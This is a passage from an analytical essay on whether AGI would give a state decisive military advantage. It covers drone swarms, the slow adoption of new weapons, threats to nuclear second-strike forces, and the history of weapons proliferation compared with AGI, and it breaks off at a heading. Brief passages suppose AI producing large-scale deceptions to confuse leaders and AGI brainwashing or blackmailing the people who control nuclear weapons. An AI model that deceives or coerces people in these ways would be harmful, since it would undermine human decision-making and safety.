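The attacker would also have to get hundreds of thousands of drones and thousands of pilots close to a city without being stopped, because each basic drone needs a trained pilot and most can fly only 10 or 20 kilometres. People would take shelter after the first wave of drones, whereas a nuclear explosion would give them no chance to do so.

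Autonomy would remove the need for pilots. Choussat argues that jamming encourages manufacturers to build drones that can find their own way, and compares this to the way overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. He also argues that few barriers remain to the mass deployment of drones intended for mass killing. That seems plausible for the software, since attacking any human being is an easier task for a drone than finding a camouflaged gun. Getting the swarm within range is still a problem, although in June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 drones into Russia on lorries and attacked airfields thousands of kilometres from the front.

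MacAskill and Moorhouse think that attacking with drones currently costs much less than defending against them. But defences are improving, and both armies in Ukraine now hang nets over roads and ram enemy drones with cheap ones. Kallenborn himself concludes that swarms would probably be a poor strategic deterrent, though useful for assassination or for keeping an enemy out of an area. Neither a government that threatens a city with a swarm nor its enemy can be sure that the drones would get through.

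The most extreme version of the threat involves drones the size of a large beetle, each with a tiny charge of explosive or poison. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Using the drones would be harder than storing them, because they would have to find 8 billion people across every continent, and flying at that size takes so much power that most laboratory versions have drawn it through a wire.

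### From a design to an army

James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, imagines AGI devising a brilliant way to make drone swarms work. People would still have to build the factories, set up production and make thousands of small decisions, and the armed forces would have to make thousands more before they could use the swarms in battle. The people involved would disagree about what they wanted and withhold some of what they knew. Fearon argues that a more intelligent adviser would not end these conflicts. He suspects that the greatest military benefit of AGI will go to whichever country uses it to make its arms industry radically more efficient, and that this will depend more on government and society than on the AI.

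The history of earlier inventions supports him. Weapons have usually taken 15 to 20 years to get from invention to adoption, and some civilian technologies have spread much more slowly. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories took about four decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who has worked at the Pentagon, also compares AI with electricity and the combustion engine. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he says that looking for the AI equivalent of a stealth bomber misses the point, because AI would add to a country's power through many separate uses and economic growth.

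Armed forces also have to organise themselves to use their equipment well. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks on the western front than Germany. The Germans concentrated theirs in armoured divisions, gave the crews radios, coordinated them with aircraft, and defeated France in six weeks.

The Pentagon has had trouble moving quickly with AI. Its January strategy was the third in four years to promise faster adoption, according to Defense One, and it repeated a four-year-old goal of making military data centrally available. Its Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then, according to press reports. Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the department now has a "model parity" requirement, under which troops are supposed to get new commercial models within 30 days of release. At the same time, its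 managers must meet binding requirements that Congress wrote into the annual defence act.

Peacetime delays may be a poor guide to wartime, however. Ukraine went from making a few thousand drones in 2022 to more than a million in 2024, while its factories and power stations were under attack. AGI could also do some of the work that slows organisations down, such as writing contracts, checking designs and tracking spare parts. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to design the first capable robots and manage the people who build them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* similarly argues that construction could become so fast and cheap for the leading country that others could not build countermeasures in time. Both arguments depend on governments giving AI authority over money and staff, which officials might resist.

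Aschenbrenner acknowledges that "many frictions" could slow things down, but thinks a decisive advantage would not require godlike technology. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems might win before anyone had deployed them widely, by hacking and disabling an enemy's forces. This would avoid the need for factories, but it would require an almost perfect cyberattack on networks the attackers had never been able to test, and conventional forces strong enough to exploit it before the victim recovered.

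Slow adoption does not always help the weaker side, because it delays both the leader and anyone who tries to copy it. If one army needed five years to make full use of AGI and its rival needed fifteen, the first would have ten years to exploit its advantage, even if both received the same model on the same day.

#### Attack and defence on the battlefield

How much a lead is worth also depends on whether AGI makes it easier to take ground or to hold it. Fearon guesses that it would favour defenders. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons can find and hit them. Defenders could also lay remotely controlled mines. Drones have had this effect in Ukraine, where large groups of vehicles now struggle to advance without being seen.

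AGI's ability to predict an opponent would have limits. Fearon points out that a general could choose between several routes by tossing a coin in private. An AGI could not work out the result until the order went out, however intelligent it was, though good sensors might spot the troops soon afterwards.

Fearon also expects AI-run hacking to make commanders less confident, because they could never rule out that an enemy was inside their systems. If this affected both sides equally, it might discourage them from starting wars. But if one side could clear out every intruder while disabling its enemy's communications, it might gain a large advantage for a while. Fearon doesn't know whether that is realistic.

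Early users of a new technology have won territory before. Drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Fearon expects AGI to bring similar gains against countries without nuclear weapons, or over territory that a nuclear-armed country does not consider vital. Aschenbrenner thinks AGI would be decisive even against nuclear powers.

#### After the battle

Defeating an army does not give the winner control of a country. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even with "wonder-weapons", powerful states would find it about as hard as before to turn military strength into the political results they want. The United States and its allies controlled the air over Afghanistan for two decades, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

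Robots could make it easier to occupy a hostile country, which otherwise takes large numbers of soldiers and causes casualties that voters at home tire of. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police controlled by a single ruler. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even dictators have always depended on people who could refuse their orders, whereas an automated army could be completely loyal.

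A large lead might therefore make a war less deadly but leave the losers in more danger afterwards. Aschenbrenner's highest estimate of Iraqi deaths in 1991 is lower than the lowest common estimate for Tokyo, partly because the Iraqi army collapsed quickly and the coalition then stopped. A government with an army of obedient machines could keep killing after its enemy surrendered, without having to persuade any soldiers to take part.

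## Could AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Even an army that could beat every other army might not dare to invade a country with nuclear weapons. A country has a second-strike capability if it could retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The largest nuclear powers protect this capability by dividing their weapons among submarines, land-based missiles and bombers. To escape retaliation, an attacker would need a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables all of these weapons.

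The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that nuclear weapons were revolutionary both because of their power and because they let a country devastate its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. American bombers could reach Tokyo in 1945 only because American forces had spent years fighting their way across the Pacific. A nuclear missile can reach a city on the first day of a war, even if its owner's army is losing.

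In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about half as many people as South Korea. Before 1945, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make invading it extremely dangerous. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not enabled it to stop North Korea's weapons programme.

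Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake. So even if AGI made a country ten times richer than a nuclear-armed rival, that country might still be unable to conquer the rival.

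### What would an AGI lead be worth?

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a commentary on the website of the legal think tank LawAI, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than which country builds AGI first. If deterrence survives, they argue, the first country to build AGI will not rule the world, because its rivals can still destroy that country. If AGI threatens deterrence, they expect nuclear powers to take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, which will endanger everyone, whoever wins. If those efforts fail, fear of retaliation will no longer keep the peace.

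The winner's identity would still matter in the second case. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that a country whose rivals had lost their nuclear weapons could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world, so a government that expected deterrence to fail would have a strong reason to want to win. Their argument works better as a warning that the period before anyone wins could be dangerous even for the leader.

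A country that lost the race would also be worse off in the first case. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to use them would not have been believable. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea either. Like Fearon, they expect a country with AGI to win conflicts over less vital territory, and they add that it might start more of them. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they would have to rely on an ally's promise to defend them even at the risk of a nuclear attack on its own cities.

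*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this more limited advantage "subnuclear dominance". Its holder could overpower adversaries in most ways, for instance by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but could not remove their nuclear deterrents. Only a "strategic monopoly", which would remove those deterrents too and leave every rival at the holder's mercy, would amount to a full decisive strategic advantage.

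### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would probably allow its owner to eliminate a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He expects better sensors and analysis to find even the quietest submarines and the lorries that carry mobile missiles. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would then slip into the rival's country and sabotage its weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues more cautiously list a "transparent ocean" and the ability to pinpoint mobile launchers among several weapons that AI might make possible.

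In 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* followed a Soviet missile submarine undetected for about six weeks. But Soviet submarines of that period were noisy, and following one submarine is much easier than following a whole fleet at once. Goldstein and Salib note that AGI could improve detection equipment but could not change the physics of sound, which limits how much information about a submarine's engine can travel through churning seawater.

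An attacker would also have to hit the weapons it found. In the 30 minutes a missile might take to arrive, a mobile launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could move up to 20 kilometres from where a satellite photographed it. The launcher could then be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would narrow the search. The attacker would have to keep the launcher in view and correct the missile's course in flight. Aschenbrenner's drones would avoid the delay if they were already beside the launcher, but they could not easily wait beside a submarine.

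Fearon doubts that the attacker could find all of the defender's nuclear weapons, because the defender could respond in many ways, such as keeping some bombers in the air or burying spare weapons. He relays a suggestion from the researcher Andrew Lim that if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not reach them. However, long-range missiles could still hit them there, and satellites would have a much smaller area to search than in an ocean.

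#### Combining sensor data

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a more general argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). An attacker would have to combine reports from satellites, radar, underwater microphones and other sources into one accurate picture, a process called sensor fusion. According to Fearon, Geist draws on theoretical computer science to argue that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike is beyond any computer, perhaps even a quantum one, because there is too little information and too much complexity.

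The number of ways a computer could match detections from different sensors grows rapidly with the number of objects. If three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the detections. If decoys raise the number of objects to 40, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁵ ways, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

Computers rarely need to check every possibility, though. Air-defence systems track many aircraft at once by quickly finding a good enough match, without proving it is the best. An attacker also might not face the version of a problem that has been shown to be intractable. But a nuclear attack would require a higher standard of "good enough", because one mistake could lead to the loss of a city. Geist adds that the defender can make the problem harder at will by using decoys and other deceptions, probably with AI's help.

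### Destroying every launcher at once

Suppose a country has 200 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same probability, *p*, of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is *p*²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
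| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

A weapon with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would be outstanding by ordinary military standards, but the attacker would probably still suffer retaliation. At 99.9 per cent, the chance that at least one launcher survives is 18 per cent, slightly higher than the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. A surviving submarine would be more dangerous than a surviving lorry-mounted launcher. An American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each, and many of them have about six times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

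As in a first cyber strike, a flaw shared by every target would help the attacker, because the targets' chances of survival would no longer be independent. Suppose all 200 launchers depend on one command system, and the attacker has an even chance of cutting them off from their orders for long enough to destroy them all. If that fails, it has to rely on weapons with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. The shared flaw raises its chance of destroying all 200 from 13 to 57 per cent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.13).

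Shared failures could also ruin the attack. An error in the attacker's targeting software might spare dozens of launchers and go unnoticed until the missiles had landed. Fearon considers such uncertainty a fundamental obstacle. A disarming strike would involve thousands of steps, each depending on sensors, missiles, software or people, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day, but a first strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to prevent it.

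An attacker could test some parts of a first strike in secret, for example by tracking a rival's submarines for a year and recording how often it lost them. This would give a better estimate of *p* than a simulation could, but it would not show what the submarines would do in a crisis, or whether the sensors, missiles and cyberattacks would all work at the same time. Fearon sees no way for AGI to estimate the overall chance of success reliably, so even a leader with a working first-strike capability might not trust it.

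### Disabling command systems

An attacker might instead stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. AI is already good at breaking into ordinary computer networks, but Goldstein and Salib point out that much nuclear technology is old and simple. The first atomic bombs contained no computers, and until 2019 one American system for sending launch orders used eight-inch floppy disks. Hackers cannot reach a warhead directly because it is not connected to a network, but they might reach the systems that transmit launch orders.

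Fearon recommends stricter air-gapping, which means keeping a system physically separate from outside networks, but this isn't always enough. Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly created, damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. Malware may get in through anyone who services a system or updates its software.

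Messages to submarines have to travel by radio, so an enemy can intercept them. Fearon suggests protecting them with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an encrypted message is unbreakable if its key is secret, truly random, never reused and at least as long as the message. Intelligence does not help an eavesdropper, because the intercepted signal is equally consistent with every possible message of that length. A superintelligence would have to steal the tables, jam the signal or persuade somebody to betray the codes.

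An attacker could also kill the people who give the orders. Aschenbrenner imagines drone swarms that threaten every enemy leader with instant death. In the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch, as far as the public knows, so an assassination could delay retaliation while officials established who was in charge. Britain guards against this with "letters of last resort", in which each prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

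Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI might produce deceptions so elaborate that leaders could not tell what was happening, which they call a "fog of war machine". A government might hesitate to retaliate if it was unsure whether an attack was real or who had launched it. But deception could also protect a deterrent, because an attacker who sees hundreds of convincing decoy launchers would not know where to aim.

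Like most cyber damage, the loss of a command system would be temporary. Fearon argues that the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered.

### Near-perfect missile defence

A country could also try to shoot down whatever its enemy launched. Aschenbrenner points to April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles from Iran. More than half of these were slow drones, which are much easier to shoot down than long-range ballistic missiles. Even if a defence could stop 99 per cent of nuclear warheads, about 15 of the roughly 1,500 that Russia deploys on its long-range forces would get through.

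*Situational Awareness* suggests that automated factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If each interceptor had an independent 50 per cent chance of hitting, a missile would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past ten of them. But assuming independence is optimistic. If the defender's radar mistook a decoy for the warhead, every interceptor might target the decoy, however many were launched.

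The attacker can also change how it delivers its warheads. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre unpredictably, and weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit before coming down. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead across an ocean, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. In 2002, the United States had withdrawn from the treaty limiting such defences. Poseidon is some evidence that a nuclear power will respond to better defences well before they are perfect.

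If missiles stopped working altogether, a government could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's country before a war. Fearon observes that large quantities of drugs cross borders despite great efforts to stop them, and the same smuggling routes could carry bombs. A ship could also release a nuclear-armed underwater drone near a port. Fearon says it "would really be something" if AGI could detect every such attempt.

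Smuggled weapons might deter an attack, but they would be dangerous for everyone. Thieves could steal one, or customs officers might find one in peacetime, which could bring the two countries close to war. The government that hid them would also have less control over them than over missiles on its own bases. A successful missile shield might therefore leave its owner less safe.

### What could a superintelligence not do?

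Aschenbrenner also raises the possibility of new technologies, including a way of "remotely deactivating all the nukes". He does not say how this would work, and nobody can design a defence against an unknown mechanism. Fearon calls this style of argument "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, if one person proposes isolating the command network, the other replies that AGI could brainwash the officers who run it.

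Fearon argues that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, useful debate about policy becomes impossible, because there would be endless threats and no protection from any of them. The only rational response would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

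He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not predict a private coin toss, which a general could use to choose a route, a submarine's patrol area or a launcher's next hiding place. It also could not reliably predict the result of a particular complicated process, such as whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because too many small and unseen events affect the outcome. It might build better simulations of a nuclear war, but people would struggle to tell whether its forecasts were accurate or dangerously misleading without real nuclear wars to check them against.

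Geist and Alvin Moon look for limits of this kind in the RAND working paper *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025). According to Fearon, they consider constraints from physics and from computational complexity, the study of how much work different problems require. These constraints apply to any machine, however clever it is.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that humans can judge what a superintelligence could do. They suggest that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon has doubts about defining something that people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses, which were hard to conceive of before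 modern medicine.

The comparison with gorillas does not refute Fearon's particular limits, because a human can't predict a fair coin toss any better than a gorilla can. But humans overpowered gorillas with guns, which no gorilla would have foreseen and which did not require beating any such limit. Fearon's limits are therefore reassuring only if they block every way of disarming a nuclear power, and he admits a possible exception. He is "not sure what could be done" if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons.

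Fearon's case is stronger against AGI that matches good human experts than against superintelligence, although he intends it to cover both. Human experts have worked on finding submarines and intercepting missiles for more than 60 years without finding a way to prevent retaliation. Many more experts of the same quality would speed up that work, but they would still have to search the same oceans with few realistic tests, against an opponent with experts of its own. We can only guess how far a much greater intelligence could get, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Fearon has much evidence for his confidence.

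### How large a lead?

The chance of a disarming strike would also depend on how far behind the other country was. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that no single advance in AI may be enough to dominate a rival only slightly behind. If AI progressed through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one close behind it. They also think the leader would struggle to open such a large gap, because a capable state could steal its model weights.

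A rival with slightly weaker AI could use it to design decoys, look for flaws in its own command network and plan unpredictable movements. It might make some of these changes in months, but replacing a submarine fleet takes decades, which is why the tenfold acceleration of undersea sensing that Pruet and colleagues imagine would be so disruptive. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that stay unchanged. He expects the threatened country to respond, but says how quickly and effectively it did so would depend on its politics and organisations.

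Secrecy could matter as much as speed. If a country announced that it could track every submarine, its rivals would start looking for other ways to protect their weapons, which they might not know they needed to do if it kept quiet. Its best chance of defeating their deterrent would therefore come from an unannounced breakthrough, but like a hidden cyber weapon, the breakthrough could not intimidate anyone while it stayed secret.

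### Fear of a first strike

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. A government can wait to confirm such a warning if it is confident its weapons would survive, but it has a reason to launch before the missiles arrive if it believes a first strike could disarm it.

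AGI could make states fear a disarming strike even if it couldn't carry one out. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries might make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the mere impression that a rival can locate nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. Governments that feared such a strike would put their forces on higher alert and have to take ambiguous warnings more seriously.

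Fearon shares part of this concern. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, because few leaders would find the possible gains worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. He proposes making second-strike forces more robust, which he believes is possible.

Some ways of protecting the deterrent from AGI would increase the risk of accidental nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib suggest that governments might allow more people to order a launch, so that killing one leader would not prevent retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 commanders could each order a launch alone, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of doing so by mistake or without good reason. The chance of at least one such launch in a decade would be 18 per cent.

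Governments might also build "dead hand" systems, which launch weapons automatically unless somebody keeps sending a signal to stop them. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal to weaker states that are falling behind, but they warn that AI might miss things people understand intuitively and that an enemy might manipulate it. Goldstein and Salib describe a more extreme measure, in which a weak country threatens to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory. No missile defence could stop this, but the country would also be threatening to destroy itself, and scientists disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be.

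A leading country could try to calm these fears by promising not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' deterrents. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests this could work for known technologies, such as advanced missile defence, which a treaty has limited before. Rivals would find it much harder to check that nobody was working on an unforeseen method of attack, because they might have to monitor the leader's entire research system. By the time such a method appeared, a country that had relied on the promise might have fallen too far behind to bargain for a better one.

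## Would AGI spread as earlier weapons did?

A country's advantage in AGI would last only until its rivals had something similar, and a terrorist group could misuse AGI only after obtaining a copy. Both depend on proliferation, the spread of a weapon, or of the ability to make it, to more states, groups or people. Earlier weapons spread at very different speeds. Only nine states have nuclear weapons more than 80 years after the first test, but armed drones spread from three states to dozens of states and armed groups in about 15 years.

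### Nuclear weapons

President Kennedy (1963) argued for a ban on nuclear tests in *The President's News Conference*. He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, if the test-ban talks failed, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. The talks partly succeeded that August, with a treaty that still allowed underground tests.

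A month before the press conference, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study of the countries that might build the bomb by 1973. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud's article in Asterisk, lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Of these, only China and Israel had nuclear weapons by 1973. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads, which it decided to dismantle in 1989. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

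The nine nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the world's arsenals. The number of nuclear states has grown much more slowly than Kennedy feared, but the arsenals of the first two grew enormously.

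Forecasters had earlier made the opposite mistake, underestimating how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In 1949 a US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first one, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb within months. Spies had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet one was a close copy. Soviet engineers still needed four years after Hiroshima to build it, because they had to produce the plutonium themselves.

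The two sites that produced plutonium and highly enriched uranium took more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget, while the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent. In 1964 another American laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons to design a bomb from published information. They had a credible design within three years. Knowledge of how to design a bomb had already spread without the material, which is made in plants large enough for satellites and inspectors to find.

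Scarce material doesn't explain why Sweden and Japan stopped short of building atomic weapons. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that every country able to make them had so far done so, and many forecasters assumed that this would continue. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb. The United States promised to defend allies that did not build one, while the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' ambitions. After India's test, exporters agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under international safeguards. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the UN imposed sanctions on several countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which now has 191 signatories, gave governments a way to show their neighbours that they were not building a bomb.

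The treaty relies on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023), from the British think tank Chatham House, calls the agency's record "extraordinarily successful", except for Iraq in the late 1980s. Robichaud is less impressed, because under the basic agreement each country declares which sites the agency may inspect. Inspectors discovered only in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. He thinks a careful, patient cheater would probably succeed. If so, there are few nuclear states mainly because few governments have been determined to become one.

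Governments can change their minds. SIPRI reports that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and that Germany and other European countries want to be protected by French and British nuclear weapons.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons don't require a material as hard to obtain as plutonium. Many dangerous pathogens occur in nature, and laboratories keep samples for research. In the 1980s Iraq bought anthrax cultures from an American organisation that supplies them to scientists.

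Even so, probably no more than two dozen states have ever had a biological weapons programme. Generals had good reasons to dislike these weapons. Sunlight kills many pathogens, the wind can blow them back towards the attacker, and victims may keep fighting for days before they fall ill. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, when it already had a nuclear arsenal to deter its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. More than 180 states have joined it.

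The convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union began breaking it almost immediately. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. The wider Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies had suspicions but learned the programme's size only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

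Inspectors might not have found it quickly either, because a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. The UN teams that entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had far more freedom than inspectors normally get, but Iraq still took four years to admit that it had made biological weapons.

This history gives mixed evidence about proliferation. Few states seem to have wanted biological weapons, even though the ingredients were easy to get. But nobody can be sure how many had them, since the largest known programme stayed hidden for most of two decades.

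### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons spread quickly among countries that already had the industry to make them. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial product, and dye factories could make more advanced agents. Germany released chlorine near Ypres on 22 April 1915, Britain replied with its own five months later, and by 1918 all the main armies were using gas. Gas is usually estimated to have killed about 90,000 people during the war.

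The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but let countries keep them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the Second World War the European armies had large stocks but hardly used them in battle, partly because their enemies had gas and masks too. Restraint was weaker where the victims could not retaliate. In 1988 Iraqi forces killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas in the town of Halabja.

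The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession as well as use and, unlike the treaty on biological weapons, has inspectors. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that member states had declared. Inspectors could check the work because armies need chemical weapons in bulk, and an official can weigh a tank of mustard agent and watch it being burned.

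The Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated most battlefield arsenals, but small quantities are harder to police. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but its forces went on using chemical weapons. In 2018 attackers used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

### Armed drones

The United States first fired a missile from a drone in combat in October 2001, in Afghanistan. For the next ten years, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries acquired them between 2011 and 2019, according to a count published by Michael Horowitz and two colleagues.

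Most of the 18 bought their drones from China. The United States had restricted its exports under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement that discourages sales of missiles and large drones, but China had never joined. The agreement slowed the spread only as long as every country able to sell such drones observed it. Turkey later also became a major exporter.

Armed groups used cheaper drones. In 2016 and 2017 Islamic State fighters in Mosul dropped grenades from small drones of the kind hobbyists buy in shops. Anyone can order the motors, cameras and batteries, and much of the software is free. An American Reaper drone costs around $30 million, compared with about $500 for the basic Ukrainian models.

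But a fighter with a converted hobby drone does not have the kind of drone the United States had in 2001. A Reaper can fly for a day and hit a target hundreds of kilometres from its base, while most cheap drones fly for less than an hour. Because the word "drone" covers both, the advanced version seems to have spread faster than it did, and "AI" covers an even wider range of systems.

### The five cases compared

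| Weapon | Scarce input | Cost of another copy | Visibility | Skill needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Very high | High, because of large plants and detectable tests | High | Nine states |
| Biological | Often none | Low for the agent, more for a reliable weapon | Very low | High | No state openly, though some are under suspicion |
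| Chemical | Some controlled ingredients | Moderate, and higher in bulk | Moderate for large stocks, low for small ones | Moderate | No declared stocks remain among treaty members, but some states may have secret ones |
| Armed drones | None for simple models | From about $500 to $30 million | Low until someone uses them | Low for simple models, high for advanced ones | Dozens of states and many armed groups |
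| AGI | Advanced chips and electricity | Almost nothing for the weights, but each running copy needs chips | High for large data centres, almost none for copied weights | Very high to build, much lower to use | Disputed; a few companies have the leading models, and weaker ones are free to download |

As with nuclear weapons, few people could build AGI, and satellite images could show where they were doing it. But once somebody had built it, copying it could be easier than growing a pathogen. How fast it spread would therefore depend largely on whether potential users had to train their own model or could get a finished one.

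### Chips compared with uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the best ones and depends on machines from another, ASML of the Netherlands. Nvidia dominates chip design. Robichaud suggested in 2023 that computing power was the most likely choke point for AI, since training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and required clusters of machines that outsiders could locate and observe. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson adds other physical limits, such as electricity and elite engineers, who he says number in the hundreds. He thinks the industry may need up to $9 trillion in investment over five years.

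Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China despite US controls, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have. Horowitz and Kahn see export controls as a way to gain time, which a government then has to decide how to use.

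AI chips work for years and can switch from medical research to cyberattack in minutes, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Satellites can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are doing, so verifying their use under a treaty would require other methods.

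A shortage of chips would restrict some uses of AGI more than others. Running a million copies as a labour force would take huge data centres, which few governments and companies have, but using one copy to help design a weapon would take very little computing power. Controlling the supply of chips might therefore keep a small state from matching a superpower's automated workforce, but do almost nothing to stop a terrorist cell from getting an AGI's help with a weapon.

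Even a powerful model may not need rare hardware for long. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of leading systems within a year. If the same held for AGI, a model that needed a data centre would have an equivalent that ran on a home computer within a year. However, the estimate is based on test scores, which may overstate how well small models do long, unfamiliar jobs.

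### Stolen and published weights

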